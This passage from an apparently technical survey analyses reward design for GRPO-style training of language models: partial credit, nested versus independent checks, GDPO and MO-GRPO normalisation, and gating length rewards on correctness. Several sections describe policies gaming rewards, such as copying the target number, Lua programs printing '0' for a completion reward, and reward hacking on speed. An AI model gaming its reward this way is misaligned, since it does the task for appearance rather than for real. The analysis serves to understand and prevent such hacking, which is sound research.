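The guarantee from Ng and colleagues covers every possible environment, but for a single task a designer can check which output scores highest. In Countdown, a correct expression scores highest under both decomposed rewards, so a policy that could solve every puzzle would get the most reward by doing so. Under independent checks, however, the illegal "25*4-3" scores almost as high.

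The size of the lead matters when the policy sometimes fails. Under independent checks, the policy could answer the running example with just "97". This expression evaluates and equals the target, so it earns 0.9 although it uses none of the given numbers. Copying the target works on every puzzle. A legal attempt earns 1 if it succeeds, which happens with probability $q$, and 0.3 if it only misses the target. It pays better on average only when

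$$q + 0.3\,(1-q) > 0.9$$

which requires a success rate above 86%. Below that, copying the target is the better choice, even though a correct answer scores more than a copied one. Under the nested score, "97" earns 0.2, less than a legal attempt that fails.

### When a trivial answer pays better than an honest attempt

A nested score can have the same problem if honest attempts are risky. Consider a programming task that pays 1 for a correct program and $c$ for one that runs but gives a wrong answer. Let an honest attempt succeed with probability $p$ and run without an error with probability $r$, which includes the successes. Its average reward is $p + (r-p)\,c$. A trivial program that always runs earns $c$. The trivial program pays more when

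$$c > \frac{p}{1-r+p}$$

If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time and run 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.11. With $c = 0.2$, an honest attempt earns 0.16 on average and the trivial program earns 0.2. The threshold changes a lot with both probabilities:

| Honest attempts that succeed | Threshold for $c$ if 60% run | Threshold for $c$ if 90% run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
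| 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trivial program can earn a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only because the honest attempt might crash. If every honest attempt ran, even a failed one would earn $c$, so the trivial program would have no advantage, however hard the problem was. A model that already writes clean code in the language can therefore be given a larger reward for running before the trivial program becomes the better choice.

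This could explain the Lua programs in *Agnostics* that printed "0" to collect the 0.2 reward for finishing. If 60% of honest attempts ran to completion, they would earn a higher average reward than printing "0" only on problems that the model solved more than 10% of the time. Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, the success rate on each problem matters more than the overall average. A model that succeeds in 11% of attempts overall may almost never solve most of the problems.

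The same comparison suggests another reason why half credit did not stop the tool-calling model that Kulkarni and colleagues trained short of the full solution. A call to a safe tool earns 5 points, and a chain with one wrong parameter name earns 3.75. Compared with the safe call, an honest attempt therefore loses only 1.25 points if it gets one name wrong and gains 5 if it succeeds. If 40% of honest attempts failed because of one wrong parameter name, honest attempts would earn more on average than safe calls whenever the success rate was above 10%, the same threshold as in the programming example, where the partial reward was 0.2 out of 1.

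In both cases, the comparison depends on the policy's current ability. A policy that could solve every problem would get more reward by doing so, but a policy improves at solving when it makes real attempts and the reward reinforces the successful ones. As training makes trivial programs more common, these attempts become rarer and $p$ is less likely to rise. A shortcut that yields the most reward only early in training can therefore persist. One remedy is gating, for example rewarding a component only when the output also passes some tests.

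### Groups in which every response fails

GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer even when the correct one would score far more, because it only compares the responses it has sampled. Take the Countdown responses (a) to (d) without the correct response (e):

| Response | Nested: score | Nested: advantage | Independent: score | Independent: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) no answer tags | 0 | -1.34 | 0 | -0.93 |
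| (b) "25*4-" | 0.1 | -0.45 | 0.1 | -0.64 |
| (c) "25*4-3" | 0.2 | +0.45 | 0.9 | +1.65 |
| (d) "25*4+6-3" | 0.3 | +1.34 | 0.3 | -0.07 |

Under the nested score, the legal attempt that came to 103 has an advantage of -0.06 when the group includes the correct response and +1.34 when it doesn't. The higher figure is 70% of the +1.92 that the correct response received. It is this large mostly because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the legal attempt would get +0.15, which is 22% of the +0.68 for the correct response.

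Whether this is better than the zero advantages of a pass-or-fail reward depends on which failure the nested score reinforces. Reinforcing "25*4+6-3" seems useful here, because swapping its last two signs gives "25*4-6+3", which equals 97. But the shortcut of adding up the numbers also earns 0.3.

Partial credit stops changing the policy once all the responses use the numbers legally and score 0.3. If the policy has settled on legal but wrong answers by then, it may never produce a correct one for the outcome term to reinforce.

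### How a likely answer can crowd out a better one

A policy can get stuck on a middling answer even if the algorithm never misses a success by chance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified learner with one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has an adjustable number, called a logit, and the output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The learner takes very small steps and uses the exact average effect of every output, including those it would almost never sample.

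Under these assumptions, the logit $z_y$ of an output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $V$ is the policy's average reward. The bracket is the advantage. Because the formula multiplies it by the probability, a common output of middling quality can gain faster than a rare correct one.

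The rewards and starting probabilities below come from one of the team's demonstrations, which has five outputs. The other columns follow from the formula. The average reward at the start is 0.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.05 | +1 | +0.05 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.50 | +0.8 | +0.40 |
| Each of three bad outputs | -1 | 0.15 | -1 | -0.15 |

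The middling output's logit rises eight times as fast as the correct one's. An output becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. That average rises at a rate of 0.135, faster than the correct output's logit, so the correct output starts to become less likely even though it has the largest advantage.

If a pass-or-fail reward gives the middling output -1 as well, the average reward drops to -0.9. Only the correct output then has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the first step.

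The partial reward fails here even though it gives GRPO varied scores at the start of training, when their variance is 0.82 with partial credit and 0.19 without it. Shang and colleagues point out that the variation disappears later, as the policy concentrates on the middling output and nearly all the scores become the same.

#### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares two training runs that start from the same policy. The first gives the middling output its middling reward, and the second gives it the lowest reward. The theorem shows that if the correct output is rare enough at the start, the first run can take arbitrarily more time than the second to get close to the highest possible reward.

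In the proof, the correct output starts with a small probability $\pi_0$. With partial credit, this probability keeps falling until the policy almost always produces the middling output. At that point, the middling output's advantage is close to zero because its reward is nearly the average. The correct output still has a positive advantage, but its probability is so small that its logit hardly changes. The time needed to leave this region is at least proportional to $\pi_0^{-14/13}$.

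Without partial credit, the probability of the correct output rises throughout training, and the learner gets close to the best reward in a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0$. The difference between this time and the time taken with partial credit grows without limit as $\pi_0$ shrinks.

However, both times grow as the correct output becomes rarer, and their ratio may grow slowly. The ratio of the two bounds is $\pi_0^{-1/13}$, which grows by a factor of only 2.9 when the correct output becomes a million times rarer. The real delay may be much longer than the bounds require, but the theorem does not prove that pass-or-fail learning is fast when success is rare.

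The theorem's conditions are also narrow, since they imply that the policy already produces the middling output more than 88% of the time before training. The effect can occur outside this range, as it did in the demonstration above, where the policy started at 50%.

#### What changes in ordinary training

The main weakness of a pass-or-fail reward is that the policy learns nothing from a group of outputs with no success. The simplified setting removes this weakness because each update uses the exact average effect of every output, so even a correct output with a probability of one in a million contributes a little. The theorem's comparison of the two rewards therefore favours pass-or-fail. Shang and colleagues saw a similar stall when they repeated the demonstration with sampled outputs, but the correct output started at a probability of at least 5%, which is high for a hard problem.

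The simplified learner also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose a GRPO group of eight contains one correct output and seven middling ones. The correct output gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the middling reward is 0.3 or 0.8. GRPO should therefore escape a partial solution more easily when the problem is a small difference in reward. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help when the correct output is too rare to appear in the group.

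### Failures that resemble the solution

When each output has its own logit, making one more likely has no special effect on any other. A neural network is different because outputs such as "25*4+6-3" and "25*4-6+3" share most of their tokens, so training on one probably affects the other.

Shang and colleagues also describe each output $y$ by a list of features, $\phi(y)$. The dot product of two outputs' lists measures how an update to one output affects the logit of the other. If the middling and correct outputs have a negative dot product, making the middling one more likely pushes the correct one down. The policy then takes longer to reach the correct output, and from some starting points it never does, however long it trains.

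If the dot product is positive, rewarding the middling output also helps the correct one. The team proved that, under certain conditions on the features, partial credit then causes no extra delay. If the two outputs are similar enough, the pass-or-fail reward fails instead, because it penalises the common middling output and each penalty also makes the correct output less likely.

Partial credit can therefore help in one case and hurt in another, even when all the scores and starting probabilities are the same. This kind of similarity may also explain why the failed programs that Li and colleagues studied had opposite effects on a correct program.

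Another reason to prefer credit for legal numbers over credit for tags in Countdown is that a wrong answer with legal numbers uses the same numbers as every solution, which makes it similar to them. None of the Countdown experiments measured this directly.

### Tests with two constraints

To test the theory on language models, Shang and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each, such as a rule that the response must start with a verb. A program could check both constraints. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using one of two rewards. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied, while the pass-or-fail reward gave 1 only if it satisfied both.

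When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the partial reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while pass-or-fail training could teach it both. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Two models from other families, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed similar patterns.

The advantage of pass-or-fail was unreliable, though. In the setting where it did better, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the other half, whereas partial credit may teach it only one. The team picked the constraint pairs in the graphs as representative, so the graphs don't show how often each result would occur with randomly chosen pairs.

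The team's large samples helped the pass-or-fail reward by making it more likely that a training step would include a success. Each step used 16 prompts with 96 responses each, or 1,536 responses in total. If the model satisfied both constraints in 0.1% of responses, about 78% of steps would include at least one success, compared with only 12% if each prompt had eight responses.

#### Why doesn't the policy learn the harder constraint later?

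The theory suggests that the policy stalls because responses that satisfy only the easier constraint become very common. But under standard GRPO, the 0.5 partial credit can't hold the policy back once every response satisfies that constraint. The scores are then either 0.5 or 1, and they give exactly the same advantages as a pass-or-fail reward.

The cause must therefore lie earlier in training. Perhaps the policy learned to satisfy the easier constraint in a way that made it less likely to satisfy the harder one, just as the correct output became less likely in the five-output demonstration. For example, if the harder constraint requires an unusual layout, the policy may have learned to satisfy the easier one with ordinary layouts and stopped trying others. If so, a useful warning sign would be a fall in the rate of fully correct responses while the average reward is still rising.

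#### Cases where partial credit did better

A large difference in starting difficulty didn't always cause a stall. With other pairs of constraints, Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned both under the partial reward, even though it satisfied one far more often than the other at the start. The pass-or-fail reward also worked on some of these pairs but failed on others, often because the model almost never satisfied both constraints at first.

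Shang and colleagues conclude that the starting probabilities alone don't determine how easily the policy learns a constraint. The similarity between outputs could explain some of the difference. For instance, learning to start with a verb might not stop the policy from satisfying a rule about the last sentence, but it might make a rule about the first sentence harder to satisfy. This explanation is a guess, because the team didn't measure similarity in the language models.

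Partial credit can also be temporary. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on problems that the initial policy almost never solved. Starting with partial rewards and then switching to pass-or-fail rewards worked better than using pass-or-fail rewards throughout. Li and colleagues tried a similar switch on code and found almost no benefit, but their models could already solve many of the training problems. The switch makes most sense when the partial reward is needed only to produce the first few successes.

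#### Starting from worked examples

Supervised training on worked examples can also produce those first successes. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) used it before GRPO because reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable. The tasks test whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways, such as translating "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN.

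One study compared a pass-or-fail reward with a two-part composite reward. The first part, weighted 0.1, is the share of the required actions that appear anywhere in the output. The second, weighted 0.2, compares the output's pattern of repetition with that of the required sequence, regardless of which actions are repeated. For JUMP JUMP LTURN, the pattern is two of one action followed by one of another.

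The composite and pass-or-fail rewards each did better in six of 12 comparisons, which covered two models in six test settings. One of those settings was the average over three versions of a benchmark. The largest gap was on a test with longer action sequences, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.4% with the composite reward and 18.5% with pass-or-fail. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.8% with the composite reward and 22.7% with pass-or-fail.

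This similarity is surprising because the composite reward, as its formula is written, doesn't always rank the correct answer above wrong ones. For the same command, LTURN LTURN JUMP is wrong because it means something else, but it earns the maximum reward because it contains both required actions and has the right pattern.

This might do little harm. Shang and colleagues proved that changing the reward for outputs that are sufficiently unlikely at the start has a negligible effect on the policy over a given length of training. After seeing worked examples, a model would rarely swap the two actions, and swapping them is no easier than getting the command right. By contrast, answering "97" in Countdown or writing a Lua program that prints "0" is much easier than producing a solution.

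## What is lost when components are added into one number?

The rewards described so far are added into one total per response, which doesn't show which checks the response passed. If answer tags and a correct answer are each worth 1 point, a wrong answer with tags and a right answer without them both score 1. Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this problem long before GRPO, and their first solution was to learn about each component separately and add the results only when choosing an action.

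### A separate value for each component

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a *Q-value*, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$. It is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. If the reward is a sum of $K$ components, the Q-value is a sum as well:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q^\pi_k(s,a)$$

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) builds a method on this equation. Each component has its own subagent, which learns Q-values for that component alone. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. If each subagent reported only its highest-valued action, the arbitrator couldn't find a compromise that every subagent ranks second.

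The equation holds only if the same policy $\pi$ appears on both sides. Suppose an agent can either collect 0.7 points now for each of two components, 1.4 in total, or enter a room with two prizes and take only one. One prize is worth 1 point to the first component, and the other is worth 1 point to the second. If each subagent's value is calculated as if the agent will take the prize that counts for that subagent, each value for the room is 1. The arbitrator adds these values to get 2 and sends the agent into the room, where it collects 1 point instead of 1.4.

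Q-learning, a standard algorithm, makes this mistake when each subagent runs it separately, because it assumes the agent will next take the action that is best for that subagent. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, learns from the action the agent actually takes next. With Sarsa, the two subagents' values for the room add up to 1, and the agent takes the 1.4. Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole agent learns the best policy when its subagents run Sarsa, but not when they run Q-learning.

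van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used separate values to make learning easier for neural networks. A single component typically depends on only some features of the state, so its value function is simpler than the one for the total. Descriptions of how their method treats the next action differ. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives an update in which each component assumes its own best next action, as in the room example, and contrasts it with a later method that uses the best action for the sum. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that averages over the next actions instead. Averaging puts all the components under the same policy, but that policy acts at random.

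The idea also works with policy gradients. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a version for PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. This version learns one advantage function per reward component, computes a gradient from each, and adds the gradients. Apart from the effects of clipping, adding the advantages first would give the same update, so any benefit must come from estimating each advantage more accurately.

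GRPO has no learned value function to improve, because it uses the group's mean score as its baseline. It makes no difference whether GRPO subtracts that mean before or after adding the components:

$$\sum_{k} \bigl(r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\bigr) = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of rollout $i$ on component $k$, and $R_i$ is the rollout's total score. The order matters only when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

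### How GRPO turns different scores into the same advantage

When checks are added into one total, GRPO can give a rollout the same advantage for passing one check as for passing both. For example, consider two groups of two rollouts, scored on two checks worth 1 point each. In both groups, the first rollout fails both checks. The second rollout passes one check in the first group and both in the second, so the totals are 0 and 1 in the first group and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives both groups the advantages -0.71 and +0.71.

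With two rollouts, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between the scores, so dividing by it removes the size of the gap. The normalized scores are always ±0.71 if the standard deviation divides by $G-1$, or ±1 if it divides by $G$. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this loss of information reward collapse. They argue that a rollout that passes both checks should be reinforced more strongly than one that passes a single check.

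Their method, GDPO, has three steps. It first normalises each component within the group:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

It then adds the results, with a weight $w_k$ for each component:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k A_{k,i}$$

Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole training batch $B$, which contains the groups for many prompts:

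$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}_B(A)}{\mathrm{std}_B(A) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last step keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds components. Without it, some of the team's training runs failed to converge.

The table compares the methods on the two-rollout example, leaving out GDPO's batch step, which rescales all groups by the same factor.

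| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | -0.71, +0.71 | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | -0.71, +0.71 | -1, +1 | -1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | -0.71, +0.71 | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 1, from different checks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO gives the second group twice the advantage of the first, but so does GRPO without the division. In larger groups, GDPO produces many more distinct advantages than either version of GRPO, which Liu and colleagues treat as a finer training signal. More distinct values are useful only if the distinctions favour better responses, and we can't establish that by counting them.

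A single reward that could be 0, 1 or 2 would lose the same information under GRPO, so the example also isn't really about having several components. The loss specific to summing is that a response's advantage no longer depends on *which* checks it passed. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project on image captions, proves this for continuous rewards. If the other responses in the group stay the same, any two sets of component scores with the same total give a response the same GRPO advantage.

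GDPO can separate such responses when one check is rarer than another. Suppose that in a group of four, two responses pass only the format check, one passes only the outcome check, and one fails both. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, +0.58. GDPO gives +0.42 to each response that passed on format and +0.73 to the one with the right answer, because fewer responses got the answer right. (These figures divide by $G$.)

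In effect, GDPO is a weighted sum with weights $w_k/\mathrm{std}(r_k)$ that it recalculates for every prompt. The result is still one number per response.

### Results on tool calls

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on 4,000 tool-calling examples, using the ToolRL reward, which has a format component of 0 or 1 and a correctness component from -3 to 3. The correctness component measures how well the tool names, parameter names and values match the reference calls. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and averaged the trained models' scores over five runs.

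| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, no training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO improved both accuracy and format for both models. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one, and the larger model's format improved by only 0.6 points. These results are averages over five runs, so they are better evidence than most comparisons of rewards, which use one run per setting.

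The version without the division never learned the format, although its correctness reward during training rose about as high as GDPO's. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the scale of the two components may also explain it. If one response in a group of four has the right format, the other three don't, and all four have equal correctness scores, that response gets an advantage of +0.75 without the division. If the responses instead differ only in correctness, and one beats the other three by the full 6 points, it gets +4.5. Standard GRPO gives +1.5 in both cases. Without the division, groups that differ only in format therefore have much less influence on the batch.

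Differences in scale could also explain part of GDPO's lead. In the plain sum, correctness has six times the range of format, while GDPO normalises both components and then weights them equally. Ordinary GRPO with a larger format weight might have done as well on tool calling, but Liu and colleagues don't report that run. However, GDPO also did better in most of their coding and maths comparisons, where every component ran from 0 to 1, so the difference in range can't be the whole explanation.

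### Why the most variable component dominates a sum

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed the first two steps of GDPO about four months earlier, without the batch step or the weights. Their starting point was a theorem about how strongly each component correlates with the GRPO advantage. For a very large group, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

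where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of component $k$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. If the components are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma$. With two uncorrelated components whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage mostly follows the second component. Normalising first makes both correlations 0.71.

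The term for a pass-or-fail check with weight $w$ and pass rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its influence depends on how often the policy passes the check as well as on its weight. In the Countdown reward with independent checks, the tags are worth 0.1 and hitting the target is worth 0.7. If half the responses have tags, the format term's standard deviation is 0.05. The outcome term's standard deviation is 0.21 when 10% of the responses hit the target, but only 0.02 when 0.1% do. The format term can therefore have more influence than the outcome term when few responses hit the target, even though it has a seventh of the weight.

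A reward can also have high variance because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested this in a simple task with 50 actions and three rewards, adding noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 to the rewards. They also made the second reward partly negatively correlated with the first. GRPO, with or without the division, improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. On average, all three rewards favour the same action, so the goals do not really conflict. GRPO did badly because noise in the first reward hid the more reliable information in the other two.

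Their translation experiments do involve a conflict. They rewarded translations from English for accuracy, as scored by a neural network, and for readability. When asked for readable Japanese, a Llama model trained with GRPO sometimes answered with a simplified English sentence. The formula for Japanese readability gave one such answer 0.99. Across the Japanese test set, GRPO raised that model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

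Neither component was meant to measure overall quality, so the team had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations.

| Language and model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
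| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO came first in all five comparisons. Just removing the division beat ordinary GRPO in four of them, but with the same change the tool-calling model produced no correctly formatted output. Whether the division helps seems to depend on the components and on how much their scores vary from prompt to prompt.

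### Where separate normalisation changes nothing

Liu and colleagues give another example of information that GDPO is supposed to preserve. Three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on the first check and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Each rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The arithmetic doesn't support the paper's claim that GDPO's advantages would be nonzero.

The first check has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so its normalised scores are (+0.58, +0.58, -1.15). The second check has a mean of 1/3 and the same standard deviation, so its normalised scores are (-0.58, -0.58, +1.15). The two scores add up to zero for every rollout.

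When two equally weighted pass-or-fail checks give every rollout the same total, their scores always either cancel or don't vary. If every total is 1, each rollout passes one check and fails the other, so its differences from the average on the two checks are equal and opposite, and they cancel. If every total is 0 or every total is 2, neither check varies between rollouts.

The claim can be true with three checks. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four pass only the first check, one passes only the second, and one passes only the third. GDPO gives -0.15 to each of the two that passed the first check and +0.15 to each of the others. This small preference for rarer successes is useful if the rare check tests for a correct answer, but harmful if policies pass it by luck.

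GDPO also makes little difference when all the checks vary about equally. Take the five Countdown responses with the same independent checks and weights as before, treating the group as the whole batch:

| Response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| (a) no answer tags | -1.11 | -1.14 |
| (b) "25*4-" | -0.87 | -0.85 |
| (c) "25*4-3" | +1.07 | +1.06 |
| (d) "25*4+6-3" | -0.39 | -0.37 |
| (e) "25*4-(6-3)" | +1.31 | +1.30 |

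The checks' standard deviations lie between 0.40 and 0.49, so dividing by them hardly changes the balance between the checks. The illegal expression in response (c) still gets almost as large an advantage as the correct one, because the reward for hitting the target is given without checking the numbers used, and GDPO can't correct that.

### When a nearly learned check takes over

The opposite problem arises when almost every response passes a check. If 15 of 16 responses have the required tags, the normalised format score is +0.26 for those 15 and about -3.9 for the one without tags. (The exact figure is -3.87 if the standard deviation divides by 16, as in *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to modify molecules, and -3.75 if it divides by 15, as in the examples from Liu and colleagues.)

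Suppose eight of the 16 answers are correct, one of the correct responses lacks the tags, and the program can still find its answer. If format and correctness have equal weight, the advantages before GDPO's batch step are:

| Response | Number | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with tags | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Correct, without tags | 1 | -0.88 | -2.87 |
| Wrong, with tags | 8 | -0.88 | -0.74 |

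GRPO penalizes a missing tag and a wrong answer equally. GDPO pushes the correct response without tags down almost four times as hard as a wrong one with tags, even though the policy has nearly finished learning the format. Giving format a smaller weight reduces this effect. In this group, the correct response without tags keeps a positive advantage if format has less than about 26% of the weight of correctness.

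GRPO can also produce a penalty this large, but only when the total reward hardly varies within the group, for instance when every answer is wrong. GDPO can produce one however much the answers differ in correctness.

GDPO can also amplify noise in continuous scores. Two responses that score 0.50 and 0.51 on a minor measure get the same normalised scores as two that score 0 and 1. If the 0.01 difference is noise, it has as much influence as a real difference.

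### What other teams found

Several teams report that separate normalisation helped. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models that write down the relevant objects and relations in an image before answering a question about it. The rewards covered the answer, the format, and whether the written description was sufficient and short. Normalising them separately with GDPO improved accuracy by 2% on average compared with GRPO.

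Chen and colleagues also describe a problem with summing components that favor different responses. If one response scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity and another scores 0 and 0.95, the totals are 1 and 0.95. GRPO's division turns that gap of 0.05 into a full-sized advantage for the first response. GDPO gives both responses an advantage of zero, because each scores higher on one component. This avoids a large update based on a tiny difference, but the policy learns nothing from the pair, even if the designer cares much more about accuracy.

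In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models to be both accurate and fast, measuring speed as the number of tokens produced per pass through the network. Normalising the accuracy and speed rewards separately reduced the share of response pairs with nearly the same advantage. Without separate normalisation, training was noisier and slower and peaked at a lower reward. When every response to a prompt was wrong, the model could learn only from differences in speed, which often led to reward hacking, so they discarded any prompt with no correct response.

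In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) used GDPO without an answer key. One component rewarded a response for agreeing with the other sampled answers, and a second rewarded the model's confidence in its own tokens. Adding the two before normalising produced the variance effect from the theorem. Confidence affected the gradient about ten times as much as agreement did, and accuracy suffered.

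Separate normalisation reduced the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240. It lasted the full 340 steps only when training also penalised the small share of tokens most responsible for making the policy too certain. With that penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about 89% of its best score on grade-school maths problems, while models trained on either component alone fell to 0%.

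*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the least favourable test, in which a reward for prediction was added to the task reward of language-model agents. Under ordinary GRPO, the prediction reward made training collapse, an effect that depended on dividing by the standard deviation. When the algorithm only subtracted the mean, which kept the prediction reward at its original scale, the added reward was roughly harmless. Agents scored 51.6% with it and 52.6% without it, a difference well within the noise.

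A GDPO-style version with a cap on the prediction reward's contribution also avoided the collapse, but its two final scores, 27.9% and 32.1%, were below those of matched baselines. The capped contributions were smaller on average than those in the harmless version, so their size alone can't explain the lower scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* attributes them to normalising each component, which amplifies its variations. The same risk arises with scores as close as 0.50 and 0.51.

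*What Broke & Why* also reports poor results from four variants of GDPO. The plain version, with five components, failed. A second was unstable or crashed, a third ran out of memory around step 213 without having learned anything, and a fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. None beat a single summed reward that gave credit for extras only when the answer was correct. These results come from summaries of one project's logs, and the variants differed in more than their normalisation, so the results don't isolate the cause. The project's diagnosis is that normalising every component diluted the signal for correctness.

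That diagnosis is plausible for five components. If they are uncorrelated and have equal weight, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with the advantage, so correctness has no more influence than any other component. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a project that trains caregiver agents, objects to GDPO on similar grounds, because GDPO treats safety as one of five normalised components. It also objects that GDPO merges the rewards from all the turns of a conversation into one component before normalising. Safety can be given a larger weight, but with equal weights, a response that fails a safety check passed by half its group loses 1 point, and it can more than offset that loss by passing two other checks that half the group fails.

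## Should one component count only when another is satisfied?

In a weighted sum, a high score on one check can make up for a failure on another. This problem is clearest with length limits, because solving a hard problem often takes long reasoning, but any policy can learn to write a short wrong answer. A designer who wants short correct answers has to decide whether a short wrong one should earn any reward.

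### What each rule lets a policy trade

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $b$ be 1 for an answer within the length budget and 0 for a longer one, and let $w$ be the weight on brevity. The weighted sum is

$$R = c + w\,b$$

Gating pays for brevity only if the answer is correct:

$$R = \begin{cases} c + w\,b & \text{if } c = 1 \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the first component has a graded score, the condition becomes $c \ge \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. Multiplication scales the score for correctness by a factor $m$ that is larger for shorter answers:

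$$R = c\,m$$

A schedule keeps the sum but changes the weight with the training step $t$:

$$R_t = c + w(t)\,b$$

Suppose that on a hard problem the policy is right 40% of the time if it writes at length and 10% of the time if it stays within the budget. Its average rewards are:

| Reward for brevity | Long attempts | Short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Added, weight 1 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Added, weight 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
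| Added, weight 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Gated, weight 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Under the sum, short attempts earn more reward whenever they lower accuracy by less than the weight. With a weight of 0.5, the policy gains by trading away as many as 50 percentage points of accuracy to stay within the budget. The sum therefore prevents few such trades unless the weight is small. At any point in training, a schedule prevents no more of them than a sum with the same weight.

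When the brevity bonus is gated on correctness, a wrong answer can't earn anything by being short. But the policy can still increase its reward by giving up some accuracy for brevity. If a correct answer earns 1 and being short adds a bonus of 1, short attempts earn more on average whenever they are right more than half as often as long ones. If accuracy fell from 80% with long attempts to 45% with short ones, the average reward would still rise from 0.80 to 0.90.

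### A budget of 4,000 tokens

Liu and colleagues compared the first two rules on competition-level maths problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens.

When they added the two components, the policy quickly learned to write shorter responses. Training with GDPO reduced the share of its AIME responses that exceeded the length budget from 85.6% to 0.2%, but accuracy also fell from 55.4% to 53.1%. In a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped over the same period.

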